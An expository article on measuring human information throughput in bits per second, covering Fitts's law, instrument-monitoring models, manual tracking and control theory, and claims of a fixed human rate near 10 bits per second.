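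A is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The full range runs from the starting point to a point equally far beyond the target, so its length is 2A. The index is the number of times this range must be halved to reach W. In the third row of the table, A is 8 inches and W is 1 inch, so the range is 16 inches. Halving it four times leaves 1 inch, so the movement has a difficulty of 4 bits. It took 0.357 seconds, which gives 11.2 bits per second.

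Fifteen of the 16 combinations gave similar rates, between 9.4 and 11.5 bits per second, although their difficulty ranged from 2 to 7 bits. The easiest combination, in which the plates touched, gave only 5.6. Fitts also had people move washers from one pin to another, which gave 7.5 to 10.4 bits per second, and pins from one hole to another, which gave 8.9 to 12.6. He estimated the best performance across the tasks at about 10 to 12 bits per second.

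### What the formulas take from Shannon

Fitts started from the formula for the Gaussian channel, C = B log₂ (1 + S/N). Distance replaces the signal power S, width replaces the noise power N, and the number of movements per second replaces the bandwidth B. MacKenzie (2013) points out in *A Note on the Validity of the Shannon Formulation* that Fitts relied on a version without the "1 +", which is a good approximation only when the signal is much stronger than the noise. In the tapping experiment, however, the ratio of distance to width was sometimes as low as 1. Fitts also used twice the distance, 2A, in his index, partly to keep the index above zero. This factor of 2 does not come from Shannon, and Fitts called the choice of range arbitrary.

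MacKenzie had earlier proposed putting the missing term back:

ID = log₂ (A/W + 1) bits.

This is now the usual form, and it falls to zero when the distance does. With this formula, the 8-inch movement has a difficulty of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and the rate drops from 11.2 to 8.9 bits per second even though the movement is the same. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same index.

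Both versions use distances where Shannon's formula uses power. E. R. Hoffmann objected to this, and also pointed out that separate movements are not a continuous signal. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a stricter substitution would give ½ log₂ (1 + (A/W)²) bits per movement. The difference is small for the 8-inch movement (3.01 bits instead of 3.17) but larger for plates that touch (0.5 bits instead of 1).

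MacKenzie answers that Fitts's law is a model by analogy, with no basis in human motor control, so the only question is how well it works. This is a fair defence of using the formula to predict movement times, but a poor one of the claim that the result is a person's information capacity. Yet MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, treats that capacity as what the law is fundamentally about.

### Correcting for scatter

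Both indices use the width that the experimenter chose. Somebody who rushes and scatters taps all over the target therefore gets credit for as many bits as somebody who hits the centre every time. In 1957 the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman proposed replacing W with an effective width, computed from the endpoints of the movements:

Wₑ = 4.133 σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the endpoints along the direction of movement. Endpoints spread evenly over a width Wₑ have an entropy of log₂ Wₑ, and endpoints with a Gaussian distribution have an entropy of log₂ (√(2πe) σ), or log₂ (4.133 σ). Setting these equal gives Wₑ = 4.133 σ, so the effective width is the width of an even spread with the same entropy as the actual scatter. About 96% of a Gaussian distribution lies within this width, so if the taps centre on the target and 4% of them miss, the effective and nominal widths are equal.

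Suppose two people aim at a target 20 millimetres wide and 160 millimetres away:

| | Hasty user | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Time per movement | 0.50 s | 0.75 s |
| Scatter, σ | 8 mm | 3 mm |
| Misses | 21% | 0.1% |
| Throughput with nominal width | 6.3 bits/s | 4.2 bits/s |
| Effective width | 33 mm | 12 mm |
| Throughput with effective width | 5.1 bits/s | 5.1 bits/s |

With the nominal width, the hasty user seems 50% better. The correction makes the two users equal, which helps designers compare pointing devices because the result depends less on how much each person hurried. But the corrected throughput does not predict errors, since the hasty user misses one target in five and the other misses about one in a thousand.

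The formula also doesn't determine how hasty a person will be. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2009), in *An Informatic Rationale for the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off*, derive the trade-off between speed and accuracy from Shannon's theorem for noisy channels, but they must also postulate that people process information imperfectly and that the trade-off requires motivation.

The correction assumes that the scatter is Gaussian, and MacKenzie cites several researchers who observed this in aimed movements. The assumption matters most when the equipment records only hits and misses, as Fitts's did, because the researcher then has to infer σ from the few taps in the tails of the distribution. This is impossible if nobody misses. For the touching plates, where Fitts reported 0.00% errors, MacKenzie therefore assumes 0.0049%, which rounds to 0.00%. With effective widths and the newer index, the average rate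 for Fitts's light stylus falls from 10.1 to 9.0 bits per second, and a straight line fits the movement times slightly better.

A less obvious assumption is that the movements centre on the target. The standard deviation measures scatter around the person's average endpoint, wherever that is. Suppose the careful user lands 15 millimetres too far on average, with the same scatter as before. About 95% of the taps now miss, but throughput rises slightly, to 5.2 bits per second, because the standard method uses the longer distance actually moved. A constant error doesn't reduce the information transmitted, as with the gauge reader who is always ten units too high.

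### Finding the message and the noise

The men in Fitts's experiment always knew which plate came next, so if the plates are the signals, their entropy was zero and no information was transmitted. Fitts's bits must therefore refer to all the places where the hand might have been meant to land, but the experiment contains no such set of messages. The formula also has no encoder that turns a message into a movement, and its "noise" is a width that the experimenter picks, although noise should come from the person. The effective width fixes only the problem with the noise.

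In *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, Gori, Rioul and Guiard (2018) proposed a model of the missing channel. Beaudoin Lafon (2023), in lecture slides on the model, sums up its starting point as "aiming is choosing". If targets of width W are laid side by side, with their centres spread over a distance A, there are A/W + 1 of them, or nine for the 8-inch movement. If all are equally likely, choosing one supplies log₂ (A/W + 1) bits, which equals the newer index.

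The person's intention is the input to the channel, and the endpoint of the movement is the output. *Reconciling Fitts' law with Shannon's information theory*, by Gori, Rioul and Guiard, describes the simplest version, in which noise makes the endpoint equally likely to land anywhere within the width of the target. The endpoint therefore always identifies the intended target, and the index of difficulty equals the channel's capacity when there are no errors. Gori and colleagues later relaxed the assumption about the noise to cover nearly Gaussian noise.

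If a fraction ε of the movements miss, the model replaces ID with (1 − ε)ID. This gives 5.0 bits per second for the hasty user above and 4.2 for the careful one, whereas the effective width gave them equal rates. The rates now differ because the new formula counts only hits, so landing more precisely than the target requires adds nothing to the rate. That seems right for clicking on icons. The effective width is the better measure when the endpoint itself matters, as when someone marks a position on a map.

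Gori and colleagues also argue that only a person's fastest movements should count, because capacity is a maximum and an average includes movements the person could have made faster. Their model makes the formula consistent with Shannon's theory, but it still represents Fitts's experiment as having nine targets, seven of which did not exist.

### Aiming as repeated correction

Gori and Rioul acknowledge in *Information-theoretic analysis of the speed-accuracy tradeoff with feedback* (2018) that this first model has no feedback. The person sends one message and the hand lands, but people actually watch the hand approach the target and correct its course. In *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements* (2018), they built a second model around these corrections.

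Gori and Rioul used recordings from two earlier experiments. In one, 16 people moved a stylus 150 millimetres to a line under five instructions, ranging from maximum speed to maximum accuracy. In the other, 12 people moved a mouse cursor back and forth between two targets. Gori and Rioul lined up each person's movements at their starting points and computed the standard deviation of the position at every moment. The standard deviation grew for the first 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, while the hand covered about 70% of the distance, and then shrank as the movements converged on the target.

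The model covers the second phase, in which the message is the distance that remains:

1. The brain compares the position of the hand with the target and sends a command proportional to the remaining distance. This is the encoder.
2. Gaussian noise disturbs the command on its way to the muscles.
3. The limb moves by the best estimate of the distance that the noisy command allows. This is the decoder.
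4. Sight and the sense of limb position report the new position back to the brain, and the cycle starts again with whatever distance is left.

If the command is three times as powerful as the noise, each cycle transmits ½ log₂ (1 + 3) = 1 bit and halves the scatter. At 6 bits per second, the scatter halves six times a second. Reducing it from 24 millimetres to 1.5 takes four halvings, or 0.67 seconds. Each further halving takes the same extra time, so movement time grows with the logarithm of the precision required.

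This scheme reaches the channel's capacity without the delay of codes that need long blocks of messages, since every correction brings the hand closer to the target. It also needs no memory in the muscles, because the hand stays where the last correction left it.

The recordings fit the model fairly well. The scatter shrank at an almost constant percentage rate, equivalent to an average of 4.9 bits per second with the stylus and 6.3 with the mouse. None of the three factors (distance, width and instruction) had a statistically significant effect on the rate. The evidence is weakest for hurried movements, in which the second phase is very short. When participants were told to go as fast as possible, the estimates averaged 4.3 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

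This second model solves more problems than the first. The remaining distance actually varies from one movement to the next, so the message no longer depends on imaginary targets, and the rate comes from the whole approach to the target instead of the endpoint alone. But the model assumes that feedback is noiseless and that people use the channel as well as possible, and it does not explain the first phase.

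A good fit to Fitts's law is not enough to show that information limits movement. Crossman and P. J. Goodeve derived the law by assuming that each correction removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, with no noise or capacity in the model. Gori and Rioul reply that this model cannot account for the scatter. The logarithm is also open to question, since *Fitts' Law as an Explicit Time/Error Trade-Off* finds that a power law, possibly a square root, describes the trade-off in Fitts's own data. *A mathematical description of the speed/accuracy trade-off of aimed movement* reports that the law also fails in some other tasks, such as those in which people try to limit their scatter rather than their movement time.

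### Does throughput belong to the person or the device?

Fitts suggested that the limit lies in the central processes that monitor and organise movement. When he replaced the 1-ounce stylus with a 1-pound one, the hardest movement took 0.78 seconds instead of 0.73, and the average error rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. If the muscles set the limit, a sixteenfold increase in weight should have had a larger effect. However, everyone used the heavy stylus on the second day, so practice may have hidden part of its effect. Fitts also expected different limbs and muscle groups to have different capacities.

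Researchers in human-computer interaction also use throughput to rate devices. MacKenzie reports typical values of 4 to 5 bits per second for a mouse, about 7 for a touchscreen and about 1 for a device operated with the lips. These differences are too large for throughput to be a fixed property of the person. But people also differ on the same device. In a test of 16 people using the same model of phone, individual averages for back-and-forth tapping ranged from 4.8 to 9.4 bits per second, a wider gap than the one between mouse and touchscreen. Throughput also varied with the task, as the group averaged 7.4 bits per second when tapping back and forth but 6.3 when the targets formed a circle.

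A throughput figure therefore describes a person using a particular device for a particular task. To attribute a difference in throughput to the device, an experimenter has to give the same people the same task on both devices. Zheng and Meister list Fitts's 10 to 12 bits per second among their evidence for a general human rate of about 10, but a mouse user reaches only half that rate.

Researchers also disagree about how to calculate throughput. One method divides the index of difficulty (ID) by the movement time (MT). Another fits a line, MT = a + b·ID, and takes 1/b. For the mouse recordings that Gori and Rioul reanalysed, the line is MT = 0.13 + 0.17·ID, in seconds. The first method gives 4.3 bits per second for a 2-bit target and 5.4 for an 8-bit one, while the second gives 5.9 for every target. A device that added 0.1 seconds to every movement would lower the throughput calculated by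 the first method but not by the second.

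## Reading instruments and steering a machine

Each aimed movement has a start and an end, but much of an operator's work is continuous. A pilot watches gauges whose needles keep moving, and a gunner turns the handwheel for as long as the target is in view. Researchers count bits in this kind of work from how fast the signal changes and how precisely the operator has to follow it. The count predicts fairly well which gauges people look at most, but less well how often they look. In steering, errors depend on delay at least as much as on bits, and the standard models of pilots treat the two separately.

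### How often to look at a dial

The psychologist John Senders published a model of instrument monitoring in 1964. It starts from the sampling theorem: if a signal contains no frequencies above W hertz, readings taken 2W times a second are enough to reconstruct it. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, apply this to an ideal observer who wants to know what a dial shows at every moment. A dial of bandwidth W then needs 2W looks per second. Let A be the typical amplitude of the signal and E the error that the task tolerates, both as root-mean-square values. Each look has to supply log₂ (A/E) bits, so the dial supplies

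2W log₂ (A/E) bits per second.

A dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 hertz and an A/E of 8 needs 0.4 looks per second, or one every 2.5 seconds. Each look supplies 3 bits, for a rate of 1.2 bits per second.

The model converts bits into workload using a linear relation taken from the Hick-Hyman law. A look lasts K log₂ (A/E) + C seconds, where K is the time per bit and C covers the eye movement and the shortest possible look. Senders and colleagues consider 0.2 seconds per bit a reasonable value for K and 0.1 seconds a possible one for C. With these values, a look at the dial in the example lasts 0.7 seconds, and the dial takes up 28% of the operator's time. Three such dials take up 84%, which leaves too little time for a fourth. Halving the tolerated error adds 1 bit to each look and raises one dial's share to 36%.

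The operator's load therefore depends as much on the tolerated error as on the dial. Moray (1980) makes the same point about steering in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, arguing that a tracking task puts no time pressure on the operator until someone specifies how large an error is acceptable.

### Where people looked

Senders and colleagues tested the model on five high-school students, each facing six dials. The dials' bandwidths ran from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz and added up to 1.2 hertz, so under the model the students needed 2.4 looks per second. In earlier studies a look at an instrument had lasted about 0.4 seconds, which allows 2.5 per second, so the task should have kept the students fully occupied. The students pressed a silent switch whenever any needle moved more than 40 units from the centre. After they had practised for about ten hours, a camera filmed each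 student's eyes for about ten minutes.

The film shows fewer looks than the model counts, because nobody can see a person decide to look again at the same dial. Senders and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the next look falls on each dial with a probability proportional to its bandwidth. The 0.48-hertz dial accounts for 40% of the total bandwidth, so 40% of the looks at it should follow directly on another look at it and leave no trace on the film. Equipment faults spoiled two of the five recordings. These are the averages for the other three students:

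| Bandwidth | Looks per second required (2W) | Visible looks predicted | Visible looks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The model ranks the dials correctly and fits the middle of the table well. But the students looked at the slowest dial almost four times as often as the model requires, and too rarely at the fastest. After the correction for invisible looks, each extra hertz of bandwidth added 1.34 looks per second instead of the predicted 2. In Senders's earlier experiment, with four dials and much longer training, the figure was 2.4.

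Forgetting may explain the extra looks at the slow dials. The model allows about 17 seconds between looks at the slowest dial, and by then an operator who has read a dozen other values may have forgotten what it showed. The operator grows less certain of a dial's reading as the needle moves and as the memory fades, but the formula accounts only for the needle's movement. Senders and colleagues also suspected that their signals contributed to the discrepancy, because the signals were sums of sine waves, which made them partly predictable, and may have differed slightly in strength.

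One of the faults created an unplanned experiment. For one student, the fastest dial received no signal during the recording, so its needle stayed still. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, 9 times in the third and not at all in the tenth. By then she had spread the time she saved fairly evenly over the other five dials. This is sensible if a still needle means that nothing is happening, but the same habit takes an operator's eyes off an instrument whose sensor has failed.

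Two dials can also carry some of the same information. In another experiment, most of the movement of one dial came from the signal that drove its neighbour, and the two had a correlation of 0.9. Senders and colleagues had expected observers who noticed the connection to need less information from the second dial, because the first had already narrowed down its reading. People did look at the second dial less often than its bandwidth required. Adding up the bits for each dial separately therefore overstates the load of a panel whose instruments move together, as they do in most real plants.

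### Looking again when the needle is near the limit

The theory assumes that the observer reconstructs the whole signal, but the students only had to press a switch when a needle passed a limit. Senders and colleagues call this check-reading and consider it the more common task in practice. In check-reading, the best time for the next look depends on what the last look showed.

Their report derives a rule for that moment. Suppose the dial's mean is 0, the standard deviation of its signal is σ, and the last look showed the value Y. After some time τ, the best prediction is ρY, where ρ is the correlation between readings τ seconds apart. The scatter around the prediction is σ√(1 − ρ²). Both follow from treating the signal as Gaussian. At first ρ is close to 1 and the scatter is small. As time passes, ρ falls, the prediction drifts back to the mean, and the scatter grows. The operator should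 look again when

ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L,

where L is the limit and n sets the accepted risk. With n = 2.33, the risk that the needle is beyond the limit at that moment is 1%.

Suppose a gauge has a standard deviation of 10 units, a limit of 20, and a correlation that decays as e^(−τ/5). If the last reading was 0, the operator can wait 3.3 seconds before looking again. If it was 10, the operator should look again after 0.7 seconds, even though the bandwidth is the same.

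Senders's cameras did not record the needles and the eyes together, so he could not tell whether people follow a rule of this kind. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 measurements a second. Participants watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a marked threshold. Averaged over time, the results closely matched Senders's. In the first video, the number of visible looks per second was 0.21 + 0.61W, compared with 0.18 + 0.61W in Senders's six-dial experiments.

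However, the participants' sampling rate varied from moment to moment. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, even if it usually moved slowly. Eisma and colleagues think people notice this through peripheral vision, which fits Moray's remark that peripheral vision is useful mainly for detecting change.

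This changes the explanation of Senders's result. Moray describes beginners who go round the dials clockwise and match the sampling theorem only after hours of practice, and concludes that they have unconsciously learned each dial's statistics. Eisma's participants produced nearly the same line after 20 seconds of practice on a single dial. They learned a little during the experiment, as the slope rose from 0.61 to 0.68 by the seventh video. But most of the match probably arises because the needle of a high-bandwidth dial moves fast and is often near the threshold.

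The position of the dials, which the formula 2W log₂ (A/E) does not include, mattered more than practice. The slope was 1.00 with the fast dials in the middle of the panel, but fell to 0.44 when they were in the corners, where the eyes have further to travel.

The model also does little to predict which events an operator will miss. Eisma and colleagues counted a crossing as detected if the participant pressed the key within half a second of it. Participants detected about half of all crossings. They detected 31% on the slowest dial and at least 47% on each of the others, although the slowest dial received several times more looks than the theorem requires. This is probably because reconstructing a signal and noticing an event are different tasks. The theorem lets the observer fill in the curve between two readings after taking the second one. A person who looks at a dial every five seconds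 may know very well afterwards how it moved, but still have been looking elsewhere when a crossing occurred.

### Bits in a tracking task

In tracking, the operator moves a control continuously to keep a marker on a moving target. Throughput then depends on how closely the response follows the target at each frequency. The usual measure of this is coherence, γ²(f), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the response's power at frequency f that a linear relation to the target accounts for. The rest counts as noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency is γ²/(1 − γ²). Putting this ratio into the formula for the Gaussian channel, one narrow band at a time, and adding up the bands gives

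throughput = −∫ log₂ (1 − γ²(f)) df bits per second.

A coherence of 0.5 corresponds to 1 bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth, 0.75 to 2 bits, and 0.9 to 3.3 bits. If an operator follows a target with a coherence of 0.9 below 0.5 hertz and 0.5 between 0.5 and 1 hertz, the throughput is 1.66 + 0.5, or about 2.2 bits per second. This is a lower bound if the target's movement is Gaussian, because the formula treats any regular but nonlinear response as noise.

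Coherence ignores constant delays. A gunner who reproduces every movement 0.3 seconds late has a coherence of 1 at every frequency and, by the formula, an unlimited throughput, however large the error. If the target swings back and forth along a sine curve, the error swings too, with an amplitude of 2 sin (πfd) times that of the target, where d is the delay:

| Frequency of the target | Error after a delay of 0.3 s, as a share of the target's amplitude |
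|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 37% |
| 0.5 Hz | 91% |
| 1 Hz | 162% |

At 1 hertz, the operator would do better to hold the control still. That would transmit nothing, and the error would be only 100%.

Several researchers, including J. I. Elkind and L. T. Sprague (1961), measured throughput in continuous tracking around 1960. Baty cites this work in *Information-Processing Rate as Influenced by the Degree of Response Difficulty*, but adds that even for such a simple task it was unclear which information measure was correct.

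Tracking in separate steps avoids the problem, because the set of possible targets is known. E. T. Klemmer had people touch a lit square with a stylus as fast as they could, and a new square lit up after each touch. The information rate rose with the number of squares and levelled off towards 4.2 bits per second when the squares formed a row, and 6.6 when they formed a block. Klemmer took these to be the highest rates possible in this kind of task.

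Baty suspected that hand movement caused much of the difference, since the hand travels less in a block than along a row. Six engineers and scientists worked through 14 layouts of 4 or 16 squares, which varied in size and spacing. For each layout, Baty calculated Fitts's index of difficulty from the average distance the hand moved. With 16 adjacent squares, the block gave a rate 2.2 bits per second higher than the row. Between layouts of equal difficulty, the row's rate was higher by about 0.45 bits per second. Baty's participants were also much faster than Klemmer's on identical layouts. The main difference was that Klemmer's participants had to press down slightly, while Baty's needed only a light touch.

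As with aimed movements, the information rate depends partly on the device. Baty concludes that the design of the controls directly limits how fast information passes from pilot to vehicle, because the exchange is not complete until the pilot has responded.

### Delay and the crossover model

Engineers who design aircraft controls mostly do without bits. They want to know whether pilot and aircraft together will follow a command or start to oscillate. The standard tool is the crossover model, which describes the two as a unit. It applies when the display shows only the error, meaning the gap between the target and the machine's actual position. Aerostudents' *Human-Machine Systems Summary* gives it as

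Y(jω) = (ω꜀/jω) e^(−jωτₑ).

Y is the combined response of operator and machine to an error that varies at frequency ω, in radians per second. The term 1/jω means that the machine's speed is proportional to the error, and the exponential represents a delay. The crossover frequency ω꜀ measures how strongly the operator and machine together react to the error, and the effective delay τₑ combines all the operator's lags. An error of 1 degree therefore makes the machine move towards the target at ω꜀ degrees per second, starting τₑ seconds later.

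The model implies that people adapt to the machine. If turning the wheel sets the gun's speed, the gunner only needs to turn it in proportion to the error. If the wheel sets the gun's position, the gunner has to keep turning as long as an error remains. If it sets the acceleration, the gunner has to react to where the error is heading. The gunner and gun together behave in roughly the same way in all three cases, at least near the crossover frequency. An engineer therefore can't use measurements of a gunner on one gun in the calculation for another, although this would work with a motor.

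Stability depends on the product of the crossover frequency, ω꜀, and the effective delay, τₑ. The phase margin, which is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate before it begins to oscillate, equals π/2 − ω꜀τₑ radians. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the margin is 0.67 radians, or 38 degrees. With the same delay and a crossover frequency of 5.2 radians per second, the margin is zero and the loop never settles.

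The size of the error follows from the crossover frequency. If the target moves slowly compared with ω꜀, the error at each frequency ω is about ω/ω꜀ times the target's movement. Averaging the square of this over a target that contains all frequencies up to ωᵢ equally gives the "one-third law":

mean squared error / mean squared target movement = ⅓ (ωᵢ/ω꜀)².

When the target moves at frequencies up to 0.6 radians per second (about 0.1 hertz) and the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second, the typical error is 12% of the target's movement. If the delay rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and the operator keeps the same phase margin, the crossover frequency has to fall from 3 to 1.8, and the typical error rises to 19%. The calculation includes no noise, so the whole increase comes from the delay.

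Duane McRuer and colleagues, who developed the crossover model in the 1960s, found basic delays of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, with the longest for machines whose control sets the acceleration. Aerostudents gives a first estimate of the crossover frequency as π/2 divided by the basic delay, which would be 3 to 5 radians per second. At that frequency, the stability margin is zero. The loop stays stable because people shorten their delay when the target moves faster, while the crossover frequency rises only slightly.

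This adaptation has a limit. When the target contains frequencies above about 80% of the estimated crossover frequency, following them would make the loop resonate. Pilots then lower their crossover frequency and stop trying to track the fast movements, which Aerostudents calls regression. They pass on less of the target's movement and make smaller errors as a result. A designer who judged the pilot by throughput alone could mistake this for poor performance.

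### The remnant and the optimal control model

The crossover model covers only the part of the operator's output that is linearly related to the input. The rest is called the remnant, and engineers usually represent it as random noise added to the output. The remnant is the share 1 − γ² described above, which lowers the coherence and so limits the throughput. Some of it may be real noise in the nerves and muscles, and some may be regular behaviour that a linear model can't represent, such as the separate "ballistic" movements that Craik described or slow changes in how a person steers. Aerostudents say that the remnant is not well understood and concentrate on the linear part.

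David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison gave the noise a more definite place in the optimal control model, which they developed around 1970. The model assumes that a trained operator does as well as human limits allow, and builds those limits in at separate points:

1. The operator sees the displayed position and speed, each with added observation noise and a delay.
2. From these old and noisy values, the operator works out the best estimate of the machine's present state.
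3. The operator chooses the movement that keeps a weighted sum of error and effort as small as possible.
4. Motor noise disturbs the movement, and the muscles smooth it.

Modelers commonly set the delay at about 0.2 seconds and the muscle lag at about 0.1 seconds. The observation noise grows with the signal. For every radian per second of bandwidth, modelers usually set the power of the observation noise at about 1% of the signal's power, and the power of the motor noise at about 0.3% of the control movement's power.

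The figure for observation noise can be converted into bits per second. Suppose the displayed position has equal power at all frequencies up to 1 hertz, which is 6.3 radians per second. The noise within that band has 6.3% of the signal's power, so S/N is about 16, and the Gaussian-channel formula gives log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits per second. This is close to the rates Klemmer found with rows of lights. The same noise setting gives about 2.5 bits per second for a signal with half the bandwidth, so the operator's capacity isn't fixed.

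In the model, noise and delay affect the operator differently. An operator who knows how the machine behaves can use old readings to calculate where it is now, so delay has little effect when the motion is predictable. It has the most effect when gusts or a dodging target change the motion after the last reading, because no estimate can include those changes. Noise has an effect in both cases, but the operator can reduce it by taking the time to average several readings.

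Baron and Kleinman, in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, extended this model to cover both steering and monitoring, for pilots who control several things at once and have to divide their attention among instruments. They calculated how observation noise and the demands of control affect the best interval between looks and the share of time for each instrument. In the extended model, the need to look comes from what the pilot has to do with the reading, which Senders's formula represents only by the tolerated error E.

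The standard models also treat the operator's delay as constant. *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a system that a person and a computer control together over radio links. It lets the person's delay vary from one action to the next, with each delay depending on the one before, and derives a stability condition that depends on both this variation and errors in the radio links.

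### The least information that keeps a machine stable

A gun stays where it is when nobody steers it, but a pole balanced on end falls over, and some aircraft would leave level flight within seconds without correction. For such unstable systems, the data-rate theorem sets a firm minimum on the rate of information needed to keep them stable.

Suppose a small deviation grows as e^(at), so that a measures how unstable the system is. A controller that knows the deviation only to within some range finds that the range has grown by a factor of e^a after one second. Each bit of information can at best halve it, so R bits per second reduce it by a factor of 2^R. The range stays bounded only if 2^R is greater than e^a, which means that

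R > a/ln 2 bits per second.

With a = 2 per second, the controller needs more than 2.9 bits per second. Skill cannot lower this minimum, and the display, the operator and the control must each exceed it.

Lupu, Sun and Mao, in *Information Rate of Human Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, compared human performance with the theorem. They had people balance a simulated pendulum on a screen by moving its lower end with a joystick. A short pendulum falls faster than a long one, so its length sets a. From 100 recordings a second, Lupu and colleagues estimated the entropy per second of the joystick's speed, or how unpredictable each new movement was, given the earlier ones. The minimum in the table follows from their formula for the pendulum:

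| Length of pendulum | Growth rate a | Theoretical minimum | Entropy of the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.86 per s | 1.2 bits/s | 2.6 bits/s |
| 6 m | 1.57 per s | 2.3 bits/s | 4.7 bits/s |
| 3 m | 2.21 per s | 3.2 bits/s | slightly less than for 6 m |

In the first two rows, the measured rate is about twice the minimum. With the 3-metre pendulum, the rate stopped rising, and people dropped the pendulum before the 60-second trials ended. Lupu and colleagues suggest that the operator can't move any faster without losing accuracy. They call their conclusions preliminary and plan to test more people.

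The comparison is imperfect because the theorem concerns transmitted information, while the experiment measured the entropy of the response, which includes noise. A trembling hand raises the entropy of the joystick's movements without conveying any information about the pendulum. The true rate is therefore closer to the minimum than the table suggests, by an unknown amount. *Human Manual Control as an Information Processing Channel*, which describes a similar pendulum study, proposes using the gap between the measured rate and the minimum to assess operators and predict their limits. That would require separating the noise from the information first.

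Lupu and colleagues also delayed the response of the 20-metre pendulum by up to one second. The rate fell as the delay grew, which they interpret as a sign that people chose their movements more carefully and relied more on prediction. A fixed delay doesn't change the theorem's minimum rate, because a controller that knows the system can calculate ahead. But every mistake grows for longer before the correction arrives. With a = 2 per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds multiplies a mistake by 1.8, and one of a full second by 7.4. A pilot can have more than enough bits per second to stabilise an aircraft and still hit the ground, because the theorem guarantees only that the deviation stays finite.

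### Trading bits against delay

Designers often have to choose between precise information and early information. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues studied this choice in *Diversity-Enabled Sweet Spots in Layered Architectures and Speed–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Sensorimotor Control* (2021). Participants followed a winding trail in a driving game while bumps pushed them off course. The researchers delayed the signal from the steering wheel, made it coarser, or did both. Delay and coarseness each increased the steering error. When a finer signal also meant a longer delay, the error was smallest at intermediate levels of both.

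Their theory explains why with a simple case. Suppose random pushes can move a vehicle by up to 1 unit in each time step, and the controller receives R bits per step with a delay of d steps. During the delay, the vehicle can drift by d units before any correction takes effect. In addition, the controller never knows the position exactly. Each step adds 1 unit to its uncertainty, and the R bits then divide the total by 2^R, so the uncertainty settles at 1/(2^R − 1). The largest possible error is the sum:

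d + 1/(2^R − 1).

Suppose each bit adds a tenth of a step to the delay, as it might if the equipment needs time to measure more finely:

| Bits per step | Error from delay | Error from coarseness | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

Going from one bit to two cuts the error in half, but going from three to six increases it by 40%, even though the controller receives twice as much information. The error from coarseness shrinks exponentially with each added bit, while the error from delay keeps growing at the same pace, so using few bits usually works best.

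Nakahira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nerves. A bundle of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which together carry more information but more slowly. They argue that the body uses both, with fast, crude reflexes for bumps and slower, more accurate planning for bends in the trail. The driver can see a bend coming, so planning can start early enough to make up for its delay. Bumps come without warning, so the response has to be fast, even if it is imprecise.

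## Whether a person has one fixed capacity

Human throughput in the experiments so far ranges from about 1 bit per second, for a pointing device worked with the lips, to more than 12, for moving pins from hole to hole. A telephone line has a single capacity, which depends on its bandwidth and noise. If people had one too, an engineer could compare it with the demands of a job and see how much capacity was left. Zheng and Meister come close to claiming that they do. Their survey in the journal *Neuron* gathers rates from laboratory experiments, paid work and competitive games, and they conclude that people operate at about 10 bits per second in all of them.

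### Copying a page and memorising a cube

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, and the typist would transmit 47 bits per second. But English is very predictable. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about 1 bit for somebody who has read the text so far. Zheng and Meister therefore calculate

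10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

They add that typists depend on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Perhaps the typist's fingers set the pace. Zheng and Meister test this with blindfold cube-solving, in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and solve it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, or about 2⁶⁵, so the solver took in

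65 bits / 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second.

A given sequence of turns solves a Rubik's Cube from only one starting position, so a correct solution proves that all 65 bits needed to specify that position got through. The turning took 7.3 seconds, which gives 8.9 bits per second. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues from such cases that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck, because perception alone runs at about the same rate.

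These are all the activities in the survey:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits recalled after 5 minutes of viewing |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | Experiments by Hick, Hyman and others |
| Tetris | about 7 | Possible placements and pieces per second |
| Typing English | 10 | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 10 | Actions per minute, 1 bit each |
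| Aimed movements | 10–12 | Fitts's experiments |
| Blindfold cube-solving | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute, 1 bit per character |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
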